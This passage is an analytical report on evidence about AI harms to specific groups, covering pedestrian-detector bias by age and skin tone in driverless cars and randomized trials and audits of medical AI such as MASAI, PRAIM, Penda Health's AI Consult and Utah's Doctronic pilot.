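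Incidents are also more likely to come to light when someone is recording. A district whose buses carry stop-arm cameras will find more illegal passes than one that relies on parents' phones, so Austin's 24 violations and Atlanta's six don't mean that Waymos drive worse in Austin. Schoolchildren have an advantage over most groups because a school district can collect evidence, write to regulators and demand changes. Usually no one films the encounters that blind people or people who sleep on the street have with driverless cars, so a lack of incident reports about these groups may only mean that incidents go unrecorded.

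How an incident was selected matters less when the question is whether a failure exists. The Atlanta video may have been unusual, but it led NHTSA to ask Waymo for records of other passes. Waymo's cars share software, so there is also more reason to act on a single incident than there would be with a human driver.

Regulators sometimes act without first establishing a rate of harm. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (November 17, 2026) reported that California had ordered Waymo off the state's freeways. Waymo said the order followed recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Road workers are among the people most at risk if a car mishandles a construction zone. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways.

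## Tests of pedestrian detection by age and skin tone

Investigators can learn from an incident only after it has happened and someone has reported it. Researchers can look for one kind of problem earlier by testing whether the software that detects people in camera images misses some groups more often than others. These tests need only photographs, so they can include hundreds of children when crash records might include two or three.

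### Boxes and miss rates

A pedestrian detector draws a box around each person it finds in an image and gives the box a confidence score. To test it, researchers draw the correct boxes by hand and compare the two. The detector usually gets credit for finding a person if the area the two boxes share is more than half of the total area they cover. A box of the right size can be nearly a third of its width off to one side and still pass. The main result is the miss rate:

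miss rate = people missed ÷ (people found + people missed)

Researchers then label each person by age, sex or skin tone, calculate each group's miss rate and subtract one group's rate from another's.

The miss rate depends heavily on the confidence score a predicted box needs to count as a detection. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, found that YOLOv12-S, a general-purpose detector, missed 6% of pedestrians when every box counted and 62% when only boxes with a score of at least 0.75 did. Lowering the threshold finds more people but also produces more false positives.

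### Children

The best-known study of pedestrian detection by age is *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), from Peking University, King's College London and two other universities. It tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets, three European and one American. Two people labeled each pedestrian as adult or child and as male or female, and a third settled disagreements, producing 20,115 age labels and 16,070 sex labels. For skin tone, the study used 3,513 existing labels for the American images.

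The table gives the percentage of pedestrians in each group that each detector missed. The first four are general object detectors, and the other four are specialized for pedestrians.

| | Adults | Children | Light-skinned | Dark-skinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6 | 42.5 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4 | 44.3 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2 | 26.1 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1 | 26.6 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
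| ALFNet | 36.6 | 53.5 | 42.6 | 44.0 |
| CSP | 37.7 | 50.4 | 61.4 | 64.8 |
| MGAN | 33.6 | 46.5 | 52.9 | 54.9 |
| PRNet | 44.7 | 61.3 | 59.7 | 59.4 |
| Average | 23.8 | 43.9 | 30.2 | 29.7 |

Every detector missed children more often than adults, by about 20 percentage points on average. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, so it is very unlikely to be due to one model or one city. The detectors missed women 1.2 points more often than men, which could be chance, though the gap was 3.4 points at night.

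The higher miss rate for children barely affects the overall miss rate, because only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children. If the detectors had found children as reliably as adults, the overall rate would have fallen only from about 24.3% to 23.8%.

Choosing a detector by the gap between its miss rates for children and adults would be a mistake. CSP has the smallest gap in the table, but it misses half of all children. Faster R-CNN misses children five times as often as adults, but it misses about half as many children as CSP does.

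Li and colleagues also report that the gap in miss rates between children and adults widened from 22.5 percentage points by day to 25.5 at night. The night images contain only about 71 children, so a three-point change could easily be chance. It is much clearer that detectors miss both children and adults more often at night. The miss rate for children was 63% at night, compared with 41% by day.

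The age gap is probably due to size. Children fill smaller bounding boxes than adults, and Li and colleagues found that the people the detectors missed also tended to have small boxes. They didn't compare children with adults of the same height in the image, which would show whether size explains the whole gap. They also labeled only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. That leaves out distant children and those half hidden by a parked car, who are probably harder to detect.

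### The skin-tone result that changed

On August 23, 2023, King's College London announced in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) that pedestrian detectors were just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians than for dark-skinned ones. The figure came from the first version of the study now called *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), which the researchers had posted earlier that month. The study had reached its third version by April 2024. In the revised results, the average skin-tone gap is 0.44 points, and the detectors miss light-skinned people slightly more often than dark-skinned people.

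Nearly all of the change comes from two detectors. Both versions break the results down by weather, and the table compares their miss rates, in percent, for images without rain.

| | Light-skinned, first version | Dark-skinned, first version | Light-skinned, revised | Dark-skinned, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.5 | 33.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| RetinaNet | 8.8 | 33.2 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| Average of the other six | 32.2 | 33.5 | 32.2 | 33.3 |

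YOLOX and RetinaNet missed a third of dark-skinned pedestrians in the first version of the study, but fewer than one in 25 in the later version. Their miss rates for adults in general also fell sharply, from 28% to 10% for YOLOX, while results for the other six detectors barely changed. The researchers therefore probably corrected how they ran or scored these two detectors. In the first version, they had also warned that "one-stage" detectors, a faster type that includes YOLOX and RetinaNet, discriminated against dark-skinned people. The study's data no longer support that warning.

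Some smaller gaps remain. RetinaNet and the two R-CNNs miss light-skinned people significantly more often. ALFNet, CSP and MGAN miss dark-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points, which could be chance, although CSP's data would also fit a true gap of seven points. In rain, CSP's gap is ten points, but the rainy images include only about 37 dark-skinned people, so each person shifts the rate by nearly three points. In low-contrast images, CSP and PRNet did worse on dark skin, while RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN did worse on light skin.

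### Earlier and later tests of skin tone

The skin-tone labels came from Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern's *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), which first drew attention to the problem. They labeled only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, about the size of a box around someone 150 pixels tall. The 2023 study's skin-tone results therefore apply only to people fairly close to the camera.

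Wilson and colleagues scored detectors by average precision, which rewards finding people and penalizes false boxes. When a detector's box had to overlap the true box by at least 75%, eight models averaged 67.1 for light-skinned people and 55.9 for dark-skinned people. With the usual 50% requirement, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4. So the detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less exact boxes around dark-skinned people. For a person half a meter wide, a box of the right size can be about 17 cm off to the side and still count as correct under the 50% rule, compared with about 7 cm under the 75% rule. That difference is unlikely to decide whether a car brakes, although an inexact box could mislead a car that judges distance from the box's height.

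The test set was also small, with 387 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculated that confirming a five-point gap would take about 12,000 light-skinned and 4,000 dark-skinned people. To reduce the gap, they made errors on dark-skinned people count three times as much during training. The strict score rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for dark-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for light-skinned people.

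*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) includes a newer test of the YOLO11 detector. In contrast to earlier findings, the detector found people with darker skin somewhat more reliably, and the researchers concluded that it had no significant bias. The test used collections of general photographs rather than street scenes taken from a car. Overall, the evidence for a skin-tone gap in pedestrian detection is weak and inconsistent, while the evidence for an age gap is strong.

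### Posture and hidden legs

Khoshkdahan and colleagues used a much larger sample, 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities, to study posture and obstructions instead of demographic groups. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, their eight detectors had a miss rate 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with their legs together than for people in a walking pose. The miss rate for people seen from the side was 3.0 points higher than for people facing the car and 6.3 points higher than for people facing away. A driver usually sees a crossing pedestrian from the side. These gaps persisted among people more than 110 pixels tall, so people appearing small in the images doesn't explain them.

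Hidden legs raised the miss rate most, by about 21 points when an ankle, knee or hip was out of sight, compared with 12 for a hidden shoulder, elbow or wrist and 5 for hidden parts of the face. Age labels would be valuable here, because a parked car that hides an adult's legs may hide a small child almost completely. People in wheelchairs may also be at a disadvantage, but none of these detector studies had labels for them.

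Extra training on pedestrian images cut YOLOv12-S's gap for leg position from 11.4 points to 5.4. But at the same threshold, its overall miss rate rose from 20% to 23%, and its gap between side and back views more than doubled.

### Models that decide whether to stop

Detecting a pedestrian doesn't help unless the car then yields. Some researchers are using general-purpose language models, including ones that also take images, to make driving decisions. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, tested whether these models treat pedestrians differently. They added a detail about the person to 3,157 written descriptions of someone about to cross and left everything else the same.

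Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped in 92% of scenes that didn't mention the pedestrian's sex, 61% when the pedestrian was a woman and 10% when the pedestrian was paralyzed. Llama-3.1 stopped at least 99.6% of the time for every disability label except "paralysed", at 95%. GPT-4o nearly always stopped, with differences of about half a percentage point between groups. The differences vary widely between models, and the largest come from Qwen-3, which would drive poorly around any pedestrian.

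The image test is harder to interpret. Photographs of the same scene with only the person's skin tone changed aren't available, so Yoldas and colleagues relied on each model's own guess about the person's skin tone. Qwen-2.5-VL stopped for 7% of the people it judged to have the fairest skin and for none of those it judged to have the darkest. In all of these scenes, the model had said that the car needed to stop. They acknowledge that this test is less robust than the one with written scenes.

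The detector studies include no evidence about human drivers. In a 2015 American field study by Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to yield. Software with a modest bias could therefore still treat Black pedestrians better than the drivers it replaces.

### From a missed detection to an injury

None of the detectors in these studies is used in a robotaxi. In the King's College London announcement, Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, argued that carmakers usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" their systems have the same biases. This is plausible for children, since a smaller body fills fewer pixels in any camera's image. The argument no longer supports a skin-tone bias, because the result it relied on has changed. The pedestrian-specific detectors missed more than 40% of the people close enough for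 a skin-tone label, so a fleet that relied on one of them could hardly have Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries.

Distance and speed largely determine whether a detection gap matters. A person's height in the image is:

height in pixels = camera's focal length in pixels × real height ÷ distance

In an invented example, a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and a detector reliably finds people once they are 50 pixels tall. It finds an adult of 1.7 meters at 34 meters and a child of 1.1 meters at 22 meters. At 25 mph, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity stops in about 15 meters, before reaching either person. At 40 mph it needs 32 meters, so it just stops for the adult but hits the child at about 26 mph. The detector's shorter range for children would therefore add no injuries on slow streets but serious ones on faster roads.

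A car also gets many chances to see someone, but they aren't independent, because whatever hides a child in one frame often hides the child in the next. If they were independent, the average detector in the 2023 study would miss an adult in five frames in a row about 0.08% of the time, and a child about 1.6% of the time. The gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to 1.5, but the child's chance of being missed would go from about twice the adult's to more than 20 times. If the detector always missed the same people in all five frames, the full gap would remain. Tests on single photographs can't measure where a real system falls between these extremes.

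Many driverless cars also carry radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Neither needs daylight or depends on how skin looks to a camera, and both can detect an obstacle that the camera software doesn't recognize as a person. They probably also narrow the gap in detection between children and adults, but a child still reflects fewer laser pulses than an adult, and no sensor can see through a parked SUV. Waymo says its car in the Santa Monica collision detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, so better detection might not have prevented it.

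### A test of the whole car

A useful test would check whether a car detects pedestrians in each group early enough to stop. A company could have people label the pedestrians in its fleet's recordings by age and skin tone, then run its complete software on those recordings, using data from every sensor. For each encounter, it would compare the distance at which the software first detected the person with the distance the car needed to stop. It would then report the share of encounters in each group in which the software detected the person too late.

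Researchers could then use simulation to replace a child with an adult in the same place, moving at the same speed, and calculate whether the car would hit either one and how fast. Runs on a test track with child-sized and adult-sized dummies would check the simulation. Simulating the same scenes with a model of an attentive human driver would show whether children were worse off than before or had only gained less than adults.

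This would take far less driving than counting injuries. If the software were too late for one adult in 1,000 and two children in 1,000, about 23,500 encounters with each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A fleet that drives two million miles a week and meets a child every 100 miles would have enough encounters with children in less than two weeks.

Crash records can't replace this test yet. Waymo's contain seven pedestrian injury crashes, too few to compare children with adults even if every report gave the victim's age. A collision record alone doesn't show whether the car failed to detect the person, detected them too late, or detected them in time but responded wrongly. To find out, an outside researcher would need the car's log, along with the logs of the far more numerous encounters in which the car stopped late but hit nobody.

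## Clinical trials of medical AI against doctors

Tests on photographs can show that software misses one group of people more often than another, but not how many of the people it misses get hurt. In medicine, researchers can measure the harm directly by randomly assigning patients to care with or without the software. If the trial is large enough, the two sets of patients will be alike in age, health and everything else, including things nobody recorded. The patients treated without the software are the human baseline. They attend the same clinics in the same months as the other patients, which avoids most of the arguments about baselines that surround Waymo's figures.

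Road traffic is much harder to randomize. A ride-hailing company could randomly assign each customer a robotaxi or a human driver, but pedestrians and other drivers would still encounter both. Serious harm is also rarer on the road, so a trial of rides would have to be enormous.

Many trials of medical AI use the non-inferiority test described earlier. It suits software meant to save doctors' time, since the software only needs to do about as well as they do.

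### The MASAI trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, which takes a lot of staff time and still misses cancers. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce this workload without missing more cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI support. After 19 were excluded, the AI group had 53,043 women and the control group had 52,872, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

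In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the AI group, a system called Transpara scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious spots. According to the trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about a tenth of the total. The radiologists recalled women in the riskiest 1% for more tests unless the alarm was obviously false. The women didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show how the software would do alone.

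In the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). They also did 44.2% less reading.

The main outcome was interval cancers, because finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that fewer dangerous ones are missed. Interval cancers are those that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The researchers decided in advance that the trial would succeed if the rate of interval cancers was at most 20% higher with AI. They chose this margin by weighing interval cancers against radiologists' workload, accepting a risk of some extra missed cancers to save time. At the control group's rate, the margin allows about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000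 women.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio is 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its limit of 1.20. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. By the usual approximation, two more in the AI group would have pushed the upper end of the confidence interval past 1.20.

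Allegretto writes in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that AI reduces interval cancer diagnoses by 12%. The trial didn't establish this, because its confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. It did show that AI could cut radiologists' reading by nearly half without a large rise in interval cancers, which is useful for a health service short of radiologists.

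Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. If these differences are taken at face value, most of the extra cancers would not have come to light during the follow-up without AI. Some would have turned up at the next screening, perhaps at a worse stage, and others might never have caused any harm. Both kinds raise sensitivity, so the gain is hard to interpret. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. Allegretto reports that the trial's team plans to study the next screening round, which should help to separate the two kinds.

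### MASAI's results for particular women

Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age and breast density. It held for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which haven't spread beyond where they began. Allegretto reports that sensitivity for in-situ cancers was 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without it.

Dense tissue can hide tumors on a mammogram, so women with dense breasts have the most to gain from better reading. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that sensitivity for women with extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it. If a tenth of the cancers were in these women, the comparison includes only about 42 cancers in one group and 36 in the other, and the true difference could be anything from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 32.

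The counts by tumor type are also small. For triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive type that some common drugs don't work on, Hall reports 12 interval cancers with AI and 16 without it. The ratio is 0.75, but its confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 1.58.

A group with a tenth of all interval cancers would have had eight or nine in each arm. Even if its ratio matched the average of 0.88, the confidence interval would run from about 0.3 to 2.3, which includes a doubling of risk. A trial would need about 2.1 million women to estimate the ratio for a group with 5% of the cases as precisely as this trial did for all women.

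The trial was unusually inclusive, excluding no one aged 40 to 74 who was eligible for screening. But it took place at four sites in one country, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and it has no data on race or ethnicity. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that the radiologists had moderate to high experience. Less experienced radiologists might rely more on the software.

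The missing data on groups matter because the software decides who gets a second reader. If it tended to score the cancers of some group of women too low, those women would lose the second radiologist more often than others. That would transfer risk to them, and the average could still look good. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study, found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score of 10 to only 45% of interval cancers, the cancers that matter most. Under MASAI's rules, only one radiologist would have read the mammograms of the rest, although many of those cancers may not have been visible to anyone. A newer version gave a 10 to more of the cancers found at screening (93.5%, up from 87.1%) but to no more of the interval cancers.

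### Routine use in Germany

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied AI in ordinary use at 12 German screening sites. Their study, PRAIM, compared 260,739 women screened with AI with 201,079 screened without it, all aged 50 to 69. The software, made by the German company Vara, tagged mammograms that looked normal and warned radiologists when they had judged a mammogram normal that it rated highly suspicious.

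The radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer, which seriously biased the comparison. Some used it to read mammograms the AI had tagged as normal and then switched to their old software for the harder ones, so the group without AI contained more suspicious cases. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how likely each mammogram was to be read with AI, based on the radiologists involved and the AI's tag. They then gave the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI.

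The correction changes the result a great deal. Before it, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without it, and recalled more women with AI. After it, they found 6.7 with AI and 5.7 without it, a gain of 17.6%, and recalled slightly fewer women with AI. The correction is reasonable because the bias worked against the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues tested the analysis with a fake intervention and found an effect of only 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a fairly large bias could remain.

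The table gives the corrected results by group.

| | Share of women | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI | Without AI | Change (95% interval) | Change in recalls (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (5.7 to 30.8) | −2.5% (−6.5 to 1.7) |
| First screening | 17% | 9.3 | 7.8 | +19.0% (−4.6 to 48.5) | −1.7% (−7.7 to 4.6) |
| Later screening | 83% | 6.2 | 5.2 | +17.9% (4.4 to 33.1) | +0.3% (−5.2 to 6.1) |
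| Dense breasts | 34% | 7.4 | 6.2 | +18.7% (−0.5 to 41.4) | −3.9% (−9.9 to 2.5) |
| Nondense breasts | 66% | 6.3 | 5.4 | +16.6% (1.9 to 33.4) | −2.7% (−7.9 to 2.9) |
| Aged 50–59 | 44% | 5.7 | 5.1 | +12.1% (−3.6 to 30.5) | −5.0% (−9.8 to −0.2) |
| Aged 60–69 | 56% | 7.9 | 6.5 | +22.6% (5.5 to 42.4) | +4.1% (−3.6 to 11.9) |

The study's margin allowed a 10% drop in cancer detection, and every group in the table stayed within it. This is fairly good evidence that detection did not worsen in any of these groups. But the smallest group contains a sixth of the women, and its interval is already about twice as wide as the one for all women in the study.

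PRAIM covers far more of ordinary practice than MASAI. It included 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers, and Vara updated its AI models three times during the study, as it would in normal use. But Eisemann and colleagues don't yet have data on interval cancers, so they can't say whether finding the extra cancers helped anyone. More than half of the extra cancers were in situ, and some of those would never have become dangerous.

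### A language model in Kenyan clinics

There are fewer good trials of AI in primary care, where a visit could be about almost anything, than in breast screening, where the task is a narrow question about an image. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report one of the best primary care trials in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. It took place in 2025 at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private company. The staff are mostly clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree.

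The trial randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to have a tool called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, read the notes the officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer could ignore. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an emergency referral or a missed diagnosis.

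Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment makes sense because clinics' patients were split unevenly between the groups, and one clinic had 329 patients with AI and only 24 without. But the benefit appeared only after adjustment and could be due to chance, so it isn't strong evidence that AI reduced treatment failures.

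The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, which was optimistic. Michigan Public reports that a trial would need about 139,000 people to settle the question. By the same arithmetic as for road deaths, settling it for a group with 5% of the failures would take nearly 2.8 million. Only 136 patients in the trial were over 55, and about three of them would be expected to have a treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the effect varied with age, but with so few older patients they could hardly have detected a difference for that group.

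The graded results look much better for the software. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and for the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with AI. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so part of the improvement may come from better-written notes. The trial found no clear improvement in specific care, such as antibiotics for fever or treatment of high blood pressure.

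An earlier study at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), had the same strength and weakness. It covered nearly 40,000 visits, and Devex reports that it found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The later trial suggests that fewer graded errors don't necessarily mean fewer sick patients.

This may be because clinicians didn't make full use of the advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts in the trial and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, and the physicians thought the officer's choice to follow it or not was unjustified in 716.

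The trial also left out people who needed emergency care, who couldn't consent because of impaired mental capacity, or whom researchers couldn't contact afterwards. Clinics would presumably use the tool for many of these patients.

### Prescriptions without a doctor in Utah

In January 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the federal drug regulator signaled that it wouldn't intervene. The software can renew about 190 drugs for chronic conditions if a clinician has already prescribed them. The list excludes controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine lab tests.

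The software doesn't yet act alone. In the first phase, which covers the first 250 patients according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a doctor must approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Later phases require checks on only a sample of renewals. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October, Utah's scheme also covered the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI.

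At launch, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, which raised agreement to 97%. Counting approval by either doctor favors the software, because a case where the doctors disagree counts as a success. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

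These figures measure agreement, not harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. But doctors were checking every case, and by the rule of three, even 250 patients without serious harm would show only that the rate of serious harm was below about 1.2%.

The state's main defense is a comparison with how Americans already get refills. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full medical record. It points out that pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill from dispensing records alone, telehealth doctors often lack a patient's earlier records, and doctors in busy practices approve refills from a queue with little individual review. Requiring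 a full record would therefore hold the software to a higher standard than several existing ways of getting a refill.

This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that a doctor carefully reviews every refill. But the memo compares how much information each route has, not how many patients it harms, and it says that data on how carefully doctors review refills are limited. It also says the comparison isn't a complete defense, because a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and missing test results matter most in long-term illness.

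The memo generally recommends only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment. For some riskier drugs, it also proposes asking screening questions about bleeding before each refill of three blood thinners and removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list. These measures protect the people most likely to be hurt by a bad renewal, and an average agreement rate would not show how those people fare.

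### Two specialists, one clinician or a fixed target

MASAI used the most demanding comparison of these studies, since its AI group had to do about as well as two radiologists reading every mammogram. Penda's tool only had to improve on a clinical officer working without it. The tool could therefore help clinical officers in Nairobi without helping experienced doctors or specialists.

Results also depend on whether the software works alone or with a doctor. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Someone could use the same trial to argue that the model beats doctors or that giving it to doctors hardly helps.

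Some trials don't compare AI with clinicians. Sánchez describes a trial in which software checked 900 people with diabetes for diabetic eye disease without a specialist. It found 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, which met targets set in advance. Those targets may be sensible, but meeting them doesn't show whether the software does better or worse than the clinicians patients would otherwise see.

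The human baseline can also fall over time. In one before-and-after study in Sánchez's review, doctors who had got used to AI during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients when working without it, down from 28.4%. The study was not randomized, so something else may explain the drop. But if AI use did cause it, a later trial against those doctors would make the software look better even if it had not improved.

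### When there is no doctor

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. The Utah memo cites an estimate that 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary care provider. Supporters of medical AI argue that for such people the software should be compared with no care, because rejecting it for being worse than a doctor they can't see leaves them without care.

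An invented example shows when the argument works. Suppose a condition seriously harms 5 in 1,000 people who see a doctor, 8 in 1,000 who use the software and 20 in 1,000 who get no care, and that 22% of people have no doctor.

| Who uses the software | Harm per 1,000 people overall | Rate ratio, everyone | Rate ratio, people without a doctor | Rate ratio, people with a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
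| Nobody | 8.3 | – | – | – |
| Only people without a doctor | 5.7 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Everyone | 8.0 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 1.60 |

If only people without a doctor use the software, they gain a lot and nobody loses. If everyone switches, total harm still falls slightly, but the 78% of people who had a doctor face 60% more risk. The "no care" baseline therefore justifies the software only for people who have no care, and a convenient app will attract others too. Utah acknowledges in its memo that nobody knows how the people who choose Doctronic differ from other patients. Mello's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, written for Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, adds that patients who renew without seeing a doctor lose a chance to get preventive care.

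Poorer patients often receive poor care rather than no care. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Poor care is the right baseline for those people, and the Penda trial used it.

The main objection is that the argument sets a lower standard for poorer patients. In the example, a regulator would reject the software for people who have doctors and approve it for people who don't. Once the software was in use, a government might feel less pressure to train and pay doctors, and a temporary substitute could become permanent. Poorer patients may also get less oversight. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, although an ethics committee and a safety board did oversee the trial.

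The objection justifies looking for something better, but it is a weak reason to withhold software shown to help people who have no other option. AI Consult cost about four cents per patient to run, so using it needn't take much money away from hiring doctors. A regulator could approve such software for a limited period, require comparisons with both no care and a doctor, and check who uses it. Utah's recommended policy would supply part of this information by requiring Doctronic to ask patients who decline to share their records why, and one possible answer is that they have no previous doctor.

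## Studies of medical AI errors by patient group

Clinical trials of medical AI rarely include enough people from any one group to show how that group fares. Retrospective audits are a cheaper way to find out. Researchers run a system on old records or images, or collect the output it gave at the time, and compare its errors between groups. An audit can cover hundreds of thousands of cases because researchers don't have to wait for new patients. But audits usually count errors rather than the harm they cause, and they often leave out doctors' errors, which also differ between groups.

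### Cost as a stand-in for illness

American health systems use software to choose patients for programs that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined how one of the most widely used tools scored 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the program if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

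The software didn't use race. It went wrong because its developer had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs, as a stand-in for how ill they were. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients' care cost $35,541 on average in the following year and White patients' care cost $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost about $1,801 a year less, probably because they have more trouble getting care and less reason to trust it. The software therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were compared with White patients, even though it predicted costs accurately. It would have passed a test of its cost predictions, even one that checked each race separately.

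Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if the two groups had been equally sick at the cut-off, the share of Black patients above it would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new versions of the software on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the 3% of patients with the highest scores when the software predicted total costs, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic illnesses. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Changing the software to predict a combination of health and cost removed 84% of the bias.

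Doctors in the study could also enroll patients who scored below the automatic cut-off. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random from patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the sickest of them 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected very little of the tool's bias. But they chose after the tool had flagged patients to them, so the study can't show whom they would have chosen without it, or whether the tool widened or narrowed the gap that existed before.

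### Missed disease in chest X-rays

For *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained software on three large American collections of chest X-rays, separately and combined (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). They measured how often it labeled sick patients as healthy. This error matters most if a hospital uses the software to decide whom a doctor sees first.

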